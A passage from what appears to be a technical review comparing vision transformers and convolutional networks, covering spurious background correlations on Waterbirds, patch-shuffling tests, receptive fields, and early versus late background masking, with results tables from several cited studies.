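With CutMix, DeiT-III-S's score rose slightly, from 76.2% to 77.6%. This may be because its pretraining had already included strong augmentation, but the architecture could also be responsible. RandAugment improved all three networks by 0.8 to 5 points.

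### A convolutional network with almost the same score

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, disputed the preprint's conclusion about the two designs. They fine-tuned an attention-free ConvNeXt-Large, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. ViT-B/16 had scored 89.3%, with a standard deviation of almost two points between runs, so the two are practically tied.

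They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, including ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and DeiTs, and found no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Networks that were more accurate on the usual mix of birds and backgrounds generally did better on the worst group too, but the relationship was loose. Many models with different average accuracies had worst-group accuracies of around 20%.

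The ConvNeXt-Large result refutes the claim that good performance on Waterbirds requires attention. But it doesn't show that the two designs perform equally well at the same size, because ConvNeXt-Large has about 198 million parameters and ViT-B/16 has 86 million. Size seems to matter, since worst-group accuracy rose by 7 points from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B in the journal version of Ghosal and colleagues' paper. ConvNeXt-B still reached only 76.7%, 12 points below ConvNeXt-Large, and part of that gap may come from differences in how the two studies fine-tuned their networks.

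Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with the same settings: 100 passes over the training data and 32 images per step. They acknowledge that these settings were poor for some ViTs and expect more tuning to help ViTs in particular. Better settings might have revealed an advantage for ViTs, so their failure to find a difference is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

### Did the network learn to recognise the bird?

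A network that labels a waterbird on land "landbird" may have failed to detect the bird's features. Or it may have detected them and given the background more weight. Suppose a network's last layer adds up two signals, each +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird":

score = 1 × (bird signal) + 2 ×.

For a waterbird on land, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies the bird as a landbird. If the weights change to 2 and 1 but the signals stay the same, the score becomes 2 − 1 = +1, and the classification is correct.

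Izmailov and colleagues tested for this with Deep Feature Reweighting, a method that Kirichenko and colleagues had introduced. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take validation images with equal numbers from all four groups, so that the background no longer predicts the bird, and compute their features with the frozen network.
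4. Train a new linear classifier on these features, and measure its worst-group accuracy on the test set.

The smallest validation groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set contains at most 532. To make the result more stable, the method repeats the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and from 88.9% to 97.2% for ConvNeXt-Large. The ResNet-50 already had the features needed to recognise most waterbirds on land, but its original last layer gave them too little weight. Its features also represented the background well. Izmailov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them to identify the background, and it reached about 91% accuracy in the worst group.

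They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with group DRO, a method that uses background labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. Group DRO with early stopping reached 90.7% without a new last layer and 89.9% with one. Ordinary fine-tuning with a new last layer did as well, at 91.1%, so group DRO had apparently improved how the last layer weighted the features, not the features themselves.

### How much comes from pretraining?

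Most of these features seem to come from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues applied the same method to networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 reached 88.2%. A ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 94%, and fine-tuning on Waterbirds raised this to only 94.3%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, especially with large pretraining sets, because ImageNet-21k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes.

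Pretraining on ImageNet-21k may therefore help because a network that can already tell a gull from a sparrow needs the background less. It might help much less with objects that ImageNet-21k doesn't label.

An experiment in the journal version of Ghosal and colleagues' paper seems at first to contradict these results. They also froze pretrained networks and trained only a linear layer, but worst-group accuracy was just 68.3% for both ViT-B/16 and BiT-M-R50x3, and 35.9% for ViT-S/16. They conclude that good pretrained features are not enough to explain ViT's robustness.

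The two experiments trained the linear layer on different images. Ghosal and colleagues used the Waterbirds training set, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of images, so the layer could reduce its error by giving the background a large weight. Izmailov and colleagues used balanced images, where the background doesn't predict the type of bird. Frozen features can therefore contain enough information to classify the bird even when a layer trained on biased images uses it poorly.

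ViT-B/16 and BiT-M-R50x3 tie at 68.3% when only a linear layer is trained on their frozen features. Full fine-tuning adds 21.0 points for ViT and 12.2 for BiT. ViT's advantage therefore arises during fine-tuning, when the two networks also use different learning rates and numbers of steps. Retraining the last layer of both fine-tuned networks on balanced images would show whether BiT's features are worse or its last layer only weights them badly.

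### Work since 2024

Few newer studies compare the two designs directly. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) come close, using the same optimiser to fine-tune ResNet, ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin networks that were all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, but they mainly studied how to handle unequal class sizes. The Waterbirds dataset has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and a common remedy is to discard landbirds until the classes are equal. Doing so would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water, and it lowered worst-group accuracy. They also found that larger pretrained networks generally do better on the worst group, but only with suitable class balancing. Comparisons between network sizes can therefore depend on how researchers balance the data.

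*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) adjusts only the last layer. On a ViT-B/16, this raised worst-group accuracy from 89.30% to 93.55% and lowered average accuracy from 96.75% to 96.16%. The starting figures and their standard deviations exactly match those of Ghosal and colleagues, so these are evidently the same networks. Even the best transformer in the 2022 comparison gave the background too much weight in its last layer.

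*$A^2$* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies with Deep Feature Reweighting of 92.9% for ResNet-50, 90.4% for ViT-S and 94.0% for ViT-B. The convolutional network falls between the two transformers, and the 3.6-point range is much smaller than the differences after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests a method for making the features of image-and-text networks less sensitive to backgrounds. With a ConvNeXt as the image network, the method's gains on Waterbirds were very similar to those in the main experiments. The paper presents this as a sign that the method works across architectures.

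Another weakness of Waterbirds as a test of background use is that the birds tend to be near the centre of the picture. In *$A^2$*, a small ViT with DINOv2 pretraining had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on centre crops and 32.4% on random crops. A network can therefore avoid much of the misleading background by favouring the centre, without learning to separate a bird from its surroundings. LaBonte and colleagues also note that some of the labels are wrong. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so even a few wrong labels could affect what a network learns about them.

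## What do images with shuffled patches show?

Some networks seem to favour the centre of the picture on Waterbirds, which would mean they use information about where things are. Patch shuffling removes most of that information. Researchers cut an image into squares, rearrange them at random and check whether the network still names the right class. In tests from 2021 and 2024, transformers kept more accuracy than a ResNet-50 of similar size, but ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional, kept more than ViT. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that a modern training recipe closes most of the gap for ResNet-50.

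### What shuffling destroys and what it keeps

Suppose a photograph 224 pixels wide shows a cow in a field. A 4×4 grid cuts it into 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide. The cow fills the four squares in the middle, which are in bold.

| Row | Original | After one random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | **11**, 4, 14, 2 |
| 2 | 5, **6**, **7**, 8 | 9, 16, **6**, 1 |
| 3 | 9, **10**, **11**, 12 | 3, 13, 8, **10** |
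| 4 | 13, 14, 15, 16 | **7**, 12, 5, 15 |

Only one of the original's 24 borders between neighbouring squares survives here, with square 3 still directly above square 7. This is typical. Two given squares can land in 16 × 15 = 240 pairs of places, and only 12 of these keep them next to each other in their original arrangement. Each border therefore has a 5% chance of surviving, and on average 1.2 of the 24 do. The shuffle removes both the cow's outline and the position of its head relative to its legs.

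Each square, however, keeps its colours, its texture and any small part that fits inside it, such as an ear or a tuft of grass. High accuracy on shuffled images therefore suggests that a network can classify from local evidence, but it doesn't show whether that evidence comes from the object or the background. The shuffled picture still contains four squares of cow and twelve of field, so a network could do well by adding up evidence from either the hide or the grass.

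Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because shuffling creates straight edges that weren't in the photograph. After ResNet-50's first group of blocks, each unit has a 35-pixel receptive field. About 30% of these fields lie inside a single square when the image is cut into 16 squares, compared with only about 1% when it is cut into 64. A ResNet may therefore fail because it needs the layout, or because nearly all its units process a mixture of unrelated pieces.

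### Random shuffles and fixed permutations

In the design described so far, a network trains on ordinary photographs and is then tested on images that are each shuffled into a new random order. Another design shuffles every image in the same way, in both training and testing, so that square 11, for example, always ends up in the top left corner. Tolstikhin and colleagues used this second design in *MLP-Mixer* (2021), as did Jelassi and colleagues in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022).

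The two designs answer different questions, as the formula for ViT's tokens shows. ViT computes the token at position i as

z(i) = E·x(i) + p(i),

where x(i) holds the pixels of the patch, E is a learned linear map and p(i) is the position embedding. If the shuffled squares match ViT's patches, a shuffle σ changes this to E·x(σ(i)) + p(i). Each patch is intact but has another patch's position embedding. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, make the same point. Without position embeddings, the shuffle wouldn't change ViT's output at all.

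ViT has to learn any layout from data, so if every image's patches are shuffled in the same order, the scrambled layout should be no harder to learn than the ordinary one. A convolutional filter always combines adjacent pixels, and near patch borders those pixels now come from unrelated parts of the scene. A fixed order therefore tests which assumptions about layout are built into a design, not whether a network trained on ordinary photographs depends on their layout. A ViT could lose no accuracy under a fixed order and still lose a lot when each test image is shuffled differently.

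### Classifying from unordered pieces

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can't use layout beyond a small area. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 ones. Since a 1×1 filter doesn't widen the receptive field, each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on an area only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A linear classifier computes the evidence for each class from each area, and BagNet averages the results:

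score for class c = (1/M) Σ w(c) · f(x(m)), where m runs over the M areas.

BagNet averages class scores from small areas of an image, so the order of the areas doesn't affect its result. With areas 33 pixels wide, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet, even though each area covers only about 2% of a 224-pixel image. With areas 17 pixels wide, it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a landmark convolutional network from 2012.

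Most of the evidence BagNet used was on or near the object, and in a picture of a deer it largely ignored the forest. But the most informative areas for the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers in front of something green, because many of the photographs show a person holding up the fish. The fingers count as background because they aren't part of the fish.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks also add up local evidence by blanking out separate regions of an image, one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the loss from blanking the regions together equals the sum of the separate losses. The two were nearly equal for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, when the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart. They differed more for deeper networks, including ResNets. VGG-16 also had 79.4% accuracy on synthetic images that kept the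 local texture of a photograph but scrambled its layout, compared with 90.1% on the originals.

These results show that small pieces of an image contain enough information for most ImageNet labels, though some networks may not use the information in this way. The results also predate the vision transformer.

### DeiT and ResNet-50

Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet validation images into grids of several sizes, shuffled the patches, and found that DeiT kept more of its accuracy than the convolutional networks. They attribute this to attention, which can adjust to the content of the other patches wherever they are. They also found that a ViT without position embeddings was reasonably accurate on unshuffled images and lost less accuracy from shuffling than a ViT with them.

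DeiT's accuracy on shuffled images peaked when they were cut into a grid of 196 squares, the number of patches it uses, because shuffling then moves whole patches intact. When Naseer and colleagues trained the smallest DeiT with smaller patches, it became less accurate and more sensitive to the size of the grid. DeiT's tolerance of shuffling therefore depends on its patch size as well as on attention.

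DeiT's stronger augmentation may also have contributed to the difference. The versions of DeiT and ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet without augmentation are a fairer comparison in this respect, and shuffling reduced the accuracy of both by similar amounts.

There are at least two possible reasons. Without reliable textures, DeiT may have learned to use larger shapes, which shuffling destroys. Or the missing augmentation may have removed an advantage that had little to do with attention. The stylised DeiT-S was also only 52.5% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, so its accuracy had less room to fall. When patches were missing instead of shuffled, the stylised DeiTs kept their advantage over ResNet-50. The abilities to ignore missing patches and to classify shuffled ones probably have partly different causes.

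### Results for each grid size

Malik and colleagues shuffled the patches of the same 5,000 easy ImageNet images they used in their tests of missing patches. The models classified 96% to 98% of these images correctly when they were intact. ResNet-50, ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have between 22 and 29 million parameters, and the other three models have between 86 and 89 million.

| Number of pieces | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
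|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.79 | 92.88 | 95.62 | 95.41 | 95.18 | 96.69 | 96.31 |
| 8 | 82.01 | 88.81 | 93.61 | 93.99 | 92.55 | 95.43 | 95.25 |
| 16 | 67.09 | 81.22 | 89.99 | 90.69 | 87.88 | 93.05 | 92.77 |
| 32 | 33.34 | 63.97 | 80.29 | 85.01 | 75.68 | 85.31 | 88.18 |
| 64 | 10.93 | 45.21 | 63.33 | 76.60 | 55.52 | 69.44 | 80.10 |
| 256 | 1.07 | 3.14 | 7.57 | 25.79 | 5.00 | 8.02 | 21.08 |

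These results suggest that a network can be less dependent on layout without attention. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, beats ViT-S by 9 points with 16 pieces and by 18 points with 64. ViT-S beats ResNet-50 by 14 and 34 points on the same grids, which by itself would suggest that attention reduces dependence on layout. ConvNeXt-B also beats ViT-B on every grid, even though ViT-B had the larger pretraining set.

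Part of ViT's deficit may come from a mismatch between the shuffled squares and its patches. With 64 pieces, each square is 28 pixels wide, which isn't a multiple of ViT's 16-pixel patch width. Only about a third of ViT's tokens contain pixels from only one square, and with 256 pieces none do. ConvNeXt and Swin start from 4-pixel patches, which fit exactly into a 28-pixel square.

Swin and ConvNeXt are again the closest to a matched comparison. With up to 16 pieces, they differ by less than one point in both the tiny and base versions. With 64 pieces, Swin leads by 13 points in the tiny version and 11 in the base version. With 256 pieces, its lead is 18 points in the tiny version and 13 in the base version. Attention may help Swin by giving small weights to unrelated neighbours.

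With 64 pieces, Swin's lead may have another explanation. The attention windows in its first layer are 28 pixels wide, the same as the shuffled squares, so each window contains exactly one square. ConvNeXt's filters are also 28 pixels wide, but they are centred on every position, so nearly all of them cross a border between squares. This alignment would help Swin even if its weights were fixed. With 256 pieces, each window contains four unrelated squares, and Swin still leads. That result is better evidence that content-dependent weights explain the lead, although even the best network is then right only a quarter of the time.

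VMamba, the state-space network that Malik and colleagues mainly studied, matches Swin without using attention. Its base version scored 80.79% on images shuffled in 64 pieces and 22.50% on images shuffled in 256. As VMamba scans an image, the information it carries from one patch to the next depends on the content of those patches. If content-dependent processing is what helps, a network can get it without attention.

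### Is it good to recognise a shuffled image?

Naseer et al. and Malik et al. treat high accuracy on shuffled images as a strength, but Qin et al. treat it as a warning because the images no longer show anything a person would recognise as the object. Qin et al. tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which was 84.1% accurate on ordinary images. When they shuffled the images in squares 32 pixels wide, each containing four whole patches, the model was still 57.8% accurate.

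With 24-pixel squares, which cut across ViT's patches, accuracy fell to 32.9%. Some of this drop comes from the smaller squares, since Qin and colleagues fine-tuned on 384-pixel images, which split into 256 squares of this size instead of 144. A comparable convolutional network scored 9.2%, apparently on the 24-pixel test. Qin and colleagues suspect that ViT's tolerance comes partly from cutting the image into separate patches, which keeps each square's content separate at the first step.

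They then trained the same kind of ViT on shuffled images only. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, only 5 points below the ordinary ViT. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, it scored 17 points below the ordinary ViT, a drop of almost half. Local features were therefore enough to classify most ordinary photographs but worked much less well on other kinds of picture.

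In another test, which bears more directly on backgrounds, they replaced patches in the centre of an image with patches from its edges. This removes much of the object in a typical photograph and repeats the scene around it. ViTs scored far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, and a ViT trained only on such images lost little accuracy on ordinary ones. This suggests that ViTs can make considerable use of backgrounds. But many objects extend beyond the centre, so the ViTs could still have used the visible parts of the object.

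To discourage ViT from using local features, Qin and colleagues added a term to its training loss:

total loss = loss on ordinary images + λ · loss on altered copies.

The altered copies are shuffled, rotated square by square, or filled in from the edges. One version of the second loss is smallest when the network gives all classes the same probability for the altered copy. Another version pushes the probabilities for the altered copy away from those for the original. With this other version, shuffled copies and ImageNet-21k pretraining, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 38.7% to 39.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed (84.4% and 84.5%).

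The gain is small, but the method lowered accuracy on the altered images almost to chance. ViTs with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs can therefore differ greatly on shuffled ones. A high score on shuffled images results from how a ViT was trained and is not an inevitable consequence of attention.

### Training recipes and local shape

Burgert and colleagues used shuffling to separate a network's reliance on shape from its reliance on texture and colour. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories, such as dog and airplane. They cut the photographs into 9 squares and shuffled them to suppress an object's overall shape, and did the same with 36 squares, each about 37 pixels wide, to suppress the shape of its parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. Twenty people took the same test and saw each picture for a fifth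 of a second.

The table gives the accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 25.6 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 25.6 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 28.6 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
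| ViT | 86.6 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| DeiT | 86.6 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| Swin | 87.8 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |
| Humans | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |

Trained with the basic recipe, ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is smoothed but only 28% when 36 squares are shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This contradicts a well-known claim by Geirhos and colleagues that these networks rely mainly on texture.

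The two ResNet-50 rows matter most for the comparison with transformers. The modern training recipe raises ResNet-50's score with 36 squares from 27.6% to 61.8% without any change to the architecture. ViT scores 63.6%, which is 1.8 points above ResNet-50 with the modern recipe and 36 points above it with the basic one. ResNet-50's low scores in the 2021 and 2024 tests may therefore be due more to its training than to convolution.

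DeiT and Swin still lead the modern ResNet-50 by about 10 points, but they have more than three times as many parameters. EfficientNet and two other convolutional designs remained much more sensitive to shuffling than ConvNeXt, which Burgert and colleagues take as a sign that architecture or capacity matters as well as training. They did not vary architecture and training recipe separately across all the networks.

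The scoring rule also affects the figures. A prediction counted as correct only if its category received a probability above 0.5, so correct predictions with lower probabilities were marked wrong. When the most probable category counted regardless of its probability, the score with 36 squares rose from 27.6% to 36.1% for the basic ResNet-50 and from 64.7% to 74.8% for ConvNeXtV2, a later version of ConvNeXt. Because the rule can change networks' scores by different amounts, differences of a few points between designs deserve little weight.

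It is less certain that the losses reflect local shape. Burgert and colleagues checked that shuffling preserves texture by measuring fine detail before and after. But they capped the measure at 1, its value for the original image, so it couldn't reflect any extra detail from the new borders between patches. They acknowledge that these borders may affect networks independently of shape. They also note that shuffling resembles some augmentation methods, which could have prepared the modern networks for the test.

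BagNet's results are another reason for caution. It classifies images well from areas 33 pixels wide, slightly smaller than the 37-pixel squares on which the basic ResNet-50 fails. The squares therefore probably still contain enough information to identify many of the objects. The ResNet may fail because it learned to combine that information over larger distances, or because the borders between squares interfere with its classification.

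The human results also make it less clear that recognising shuffled images is a fault. People kept 76% of their accuracy with 36 squares, and among the networks only CLIP came close. Qin and colleagues used many more squares, so their images may well have been unrecognisable to people. Whether a network differs from a person in recognising shuffled images therefore depends on the size of the squares, and probably on how fine the categories are.

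Shuffling reduces accuracy much less for some classes than for others. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the basic ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 squares and shuffled, but corn, zebra, bookstall and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. All of these have repeated patterns that a small square can show. Grass, water and foliage have such patterns too, so shuffling may preserve evidence from the background better than evidence from the object. Shuffling only the squares outside the object, and then only those inside it, would test this.

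## How does background information reach the decision?

A vision transformer may label a cow on a beach "ship" because of the sea. The misleading evidence may stay in the sea's tokens until the network combines all tokens just before it classifies the image, or it may enter the cow's tokens in earlier layers. Deleting the sea's tokens just before they are combined would correct the error only if the evidence had stayed in them. Experiments from 2021 to 2025 suggest that some background information stays in the background tokens and some enters the object's tokens. They also suggest that background information enters the object's features in convolutional networks, and that the amount that enters depends heavily on training.

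### How far attention reaches

Attention allows any two patches to exchange information, but a trained network may not use this ability. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far apart the patches are that each attention head connects. If a head gives patch j the weight a(i, j) when it updates patch i, the attention distance for patch i is

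D(i) = Σ a(i, j) · distance(i, j), where j runs over all patches.

They averaged this distance over 5,000 images. The average would be about 117 pixels for a head that spread its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image, and 0 for one that attended only to the patch itself.

In large ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M, the two lowest layers contained both local and global heads, while all heads in the two highest layers were global. When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not develop local heads in their lowest layers and were much less accurate. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed local heads and reached similar accuracy with either dataset. Raghu and colleagues infer that using local information early is important for good performance. Convolutional networks do this from the start, whereas a large ViT seems to need many images to learn it.

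The global heads also produce different features. Raghu and colleagues compared the outputs of first-layer heads with those of a ResNet's early layers and found that similarity fell steadily from the more local heads to the more global ones.

Attention distance doesn't distinguish objects from backgrounds. An attention head that connects patches 100 pixels apart may link a cow's face to its tail or to the sand. Attention weights also leave out the information that skip connections carry forward.

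### Effective receptive fields

The effective receptive field accounts for everything between the image and a given unit, including shortcuts. Researchers usually compute it from gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each pixel would change the unit's output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the idea and showed that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Pixels near the centre can influence the unit through many more paths than pixels near the edge. In one dimension, three layers of filters 3 pixels wide connect a unit to seven pixels, through 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. With equal weights, the central pixel would have seven times the influence of either outermost pixel.

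The effective receptive field grows in proportion to the width of the filters but only to the square root of the number of layers, so a network needs four times as many layers to double it. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) reports no consistent relationship between the size of this field and accuracy in the ResNet family. A larger theoretical receptive field doesn't reliably bring higher accuracy either. ResNet-152 has a theoretical field of 1,451 pixels and Wide-ResNet-50-2 has one of 427, but their accuracy is similar.

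ConvNeXt's wider filters enlarge the effective receptive field, but influence still declines with distance from its centre. *Fast-ParC* (2022) found this decline in a small ConvNeXt, even though its field was larger than ResNet-50's. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) found the same decline in the base version of ConvNeXt, using 1,000 images enlarged to 1,024 pixels.

Attention doesn't necessarily produce a wider receptive field than convolution. *FFNet* (2024) compared ConvNeXt-B with Swin-B by measuring the smallest rectangle that contains a given share of the influence on a central unit. The rectangle was larger for ConvNeXt at all four shares tested, covering 2.2% of the image at the lowest and 64.6% at the highest, compared with 1.0% and 41.4% for Swin. But the images were 1,024 pixels wide. Swin's last-stage windows are 224 pixels wide, which covers all of an ordinary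 input but only about a twentieth of the area of these images, so the comparison may understate how widely Swin combines information in normal use.

Raghu and colleagues found that ViT's effective receptive fields were larger than ResNet's in the early layers and became much more global about halfway through the network, while ResNet's grew gradually. But each ViT token still depended most on its own patch. This dependence was much weaker in the attention output before the skip connection was added, so skip connections seem to keep tokens tied to their positions.

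Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, emphasised how similar ViTs are to convolutional networks. In an untrained ViT, a token's attention output depended about equally on every part of the image except the token's own patch. After training on ImageNet-21k, it depended more on nearby pixels, and the receptive fields grew from layer to layer roughly as they did in ResNet-50 and VGG. *Teaching Matters* (2023) reports that ViTs learn to process local and global information in different orders depending on the training method.

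Part of the disagreement may come from how Huang and colleagues summarise a field. They divide each map of influence by its highest value, so a strong response to the token's own patch makes the whole field count as small. But many faint influences can add up, so the background can have a substantial effect even when the field looks local. Suppose the cow covers 49 of 196 patches, and one cow token has an influence of 1 from its own patch and 0.01 from each of the others. The 147 background patches then contribute 1.47 of a total of 2.95, or about half, although each would be almost invisible on the map.

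### Where a ViT combines its patches

Ghiasi and colleagues found a feature for gravel. Like the feature for grass and snow, it was inactive on the animal in the image, even though attention could have spread information about the background to every patch.

To test this more widely, they took the images that most strongly activated each feature and blacked out the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones. If activity stays with its own patches, blacking out 30% of the active patches should remove about 30% of the activity. Activity fell in this proportion in every layer except the last. The test is less sensitive to a uniform effect of context, because activity would also fall proportionally if blacking out the surroundings weakened all active patches by the same percentage.

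Ghiasi and colleagues then asked when the class token, from which ViT computes its label, needs access to the image. They removed it from the first 11 layers of ViT-B/16, so that patches exchanged information only with one another. In layer 12 they inserted a fixed class token computed without any image. The altered network still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% for the intact one. They did not retrain the altered network, so some of the 5.6-point loss may come from the unfamiliar input to the last layer.

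When the classifier that normally uses the class token was applied to single patch tokens from the last layer, its accuracy was 75.75% on average across positions and 80.16% at the best position. The classifier could therefore often identify an object in the middle of a picture from a token at the edge.

For this reason, they compare ViT's last layer to the average pooling at the end of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50. Both networks keep information local for most of their depth and then mix it across the image, but ViT learns how to mix it. If they are right, much of the evidence from grass or water stays in the background tokens until the last layer.

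Raghu and colleagues had found, by contrast, that in the final block of their ViTs, tokens from the interior of the image still most resembled their own patches. New classifiers trained on single patch tokens also did poorly, unless the ViT had been trained with average pooling instead of a class token. Ghiasi and colleagues disagree that a ViT needs average pooling to mix its tokens, since theirs did so when trained with an ordinary class token.

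The two teams used different networks and tests, which may explain the conflict. Raghu and colleagues tested single tokens from a ViT-B/32 with new classifiers, each trained on only ten images per class. Ghiasi and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 and its existing classifier, which had learned from far more images. A token can also resemble its own patch and carry some information about the whole image, so the two findings do not fully contradict each other.

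### Background tokens can hold information about the object

Information can move in either direction between the bird and the background. Ghosal and colleagues multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate where each patch of a Waterbirds picture gets its information. In their examples, including one of a waterbird on land, patches from all over the image gave the most weight to parts of the bird such as its beak and claws. The method leaves out what the layers do to the information between attention steps, and a few examples can't establish how common the pattern is.

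In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) describe a related behaviour that they call lazy aggregation. They conclude that ViTs use irrelevant background patches to represent the meaning of the whole image, and attribute this to global attention combined with training labels that describe only the whole image. To address it, they select which patch features enter the class token, which improved results on 12 benchmarks.

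*Beyond Classification* (2026) offers a theoretical argument for why training might produce this behaviour. It analyses a single layer of simplified attention in which object patches vary a lot and background patches are almost constant from image to image. The stable background patches then become a convenient place to store information about the class. The model assumes that the background itself contains no information about the class, so it doesn't describe a dataset where cows nearly always stand on grass.

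This makes background tokens harder to interpret. If a token over the grass strongly affects the answer "cow", it may carry either evidence from the grass or information that attention moved there from the cow.

### Restricting attention to nearby patches

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether long-range attention matters for robustness by blocking it. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds normally, then at test time limited each patch to attending to patches within a set distance. The class token could still exchange information with every patch.

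As Ghosal and colleagues shortened the permitted attention distance, worst-group accuracy and consistency both fell steadily. At a distance of 2, the network misclassified every image in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. They conclude that global attention is crucial to ViT's robustness.

However, the network had never trained under this restriction. A 384-pixel image contains 24 × 24 = 576 patches. If the distance applies separately to rows and columns, a limit of 2 lets an interior patch attend to only 5 × 5 = 25 patches, including itself. The softmax divides all the weight among these patches, apart from any that goes to the class token. If they previously received a fifth of the weight, each now receives about five times as much. Later layers therefore receive mixtures that they never encountered in training.

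The restricted network probably did follow the background more often, though, because disruption alone doesn't explain the result. Random guessing between two classes would get about half of the smallest group right, but the network got none right. It also can't have answered "landbird" every time, because its consistency would then have been perfect, and its consistency fell.

The ViT may have done so because the restriction damaged its recognition of birds more than its recognition of scenes. A few neighbouring patches are often enough to identify water, but identifying a waterbird may require combining its beak, feet and plumage. If the bird's features become unreliable while the water's survive, the background determines the prediction. If so, the trained ViT uses long-range attention to recognise birds, but a network trained with short-range attention could learn to recognise them in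 another way. Swin, which trains with local windows, came within two points of ViT-B/16 in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), from which Ghosal and colleagues took the idea of restricting attention to nearby patches, also included a control that blocked the same number of connections at random. On ordinary ImageNet images, ViTs lost accuracy only gradually when attention became local. Running the random control on Waterbirds would show whether losing distant connections does more harm than losing the same number at random. Fine-tuning a ViT with the restriction in place would test whether it needs long-range attention at all.

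### Removing the background early or late

Masking experiments test more directly whether background information has entered the object's tokens. In early masking, researchers remove the background from the image before the network processes it. In late masking, the network processes the whole image, and they remove the background positions from its final features. If x is the image, m a mask with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, h the network and g the final classifier, the two outputs are

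early: y = g(h(x ⊙ m))

late: y = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

where ⊙ multiplies position by position and m′ is the mask reduced to the size of the feature grid. If the object's features depended only on the object, the two methods should perform about equally well. If background information has leaked into those features, late masking can't remove it.

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) compared the masking methods on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 5,994 training images of 200 species. They then tested the networks on birds of the same species pasted onto other backgrounds, a test that later work calls Waterbird200. It is harder than ordinary Waterbirds because the network has to name the species. A separate segmentation network produced the masks.

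The table gives accuracy on Waterbird200 in percent. "Frozen" means only the final classifier was trained, and "tuned" means the whole network was. ViT's classifier used the class token, the average of the patch tokens, or both.

| Network and features | Frozen, no mask | Frozen, late | Frozen, early | Tuned, no mask | Tuned, late | Tuned, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 65.96 | 77.95 | 80.10 | 76.20 | 78.42 | 87.01 |
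| ViT-B, class and patch tokens | 76.65 | 76.55 | 86.93 | 68.36 | 74.76 | 88.81 |
| ViT-B, class token | 80.35 | 75.10 | 86.81 | 71.35 | 80.54 | 88.60 |
| ViT-B, patch tokens | 24.71 | 71.63 | 66.37 | 67.74 | 84.50 | 89.22 |

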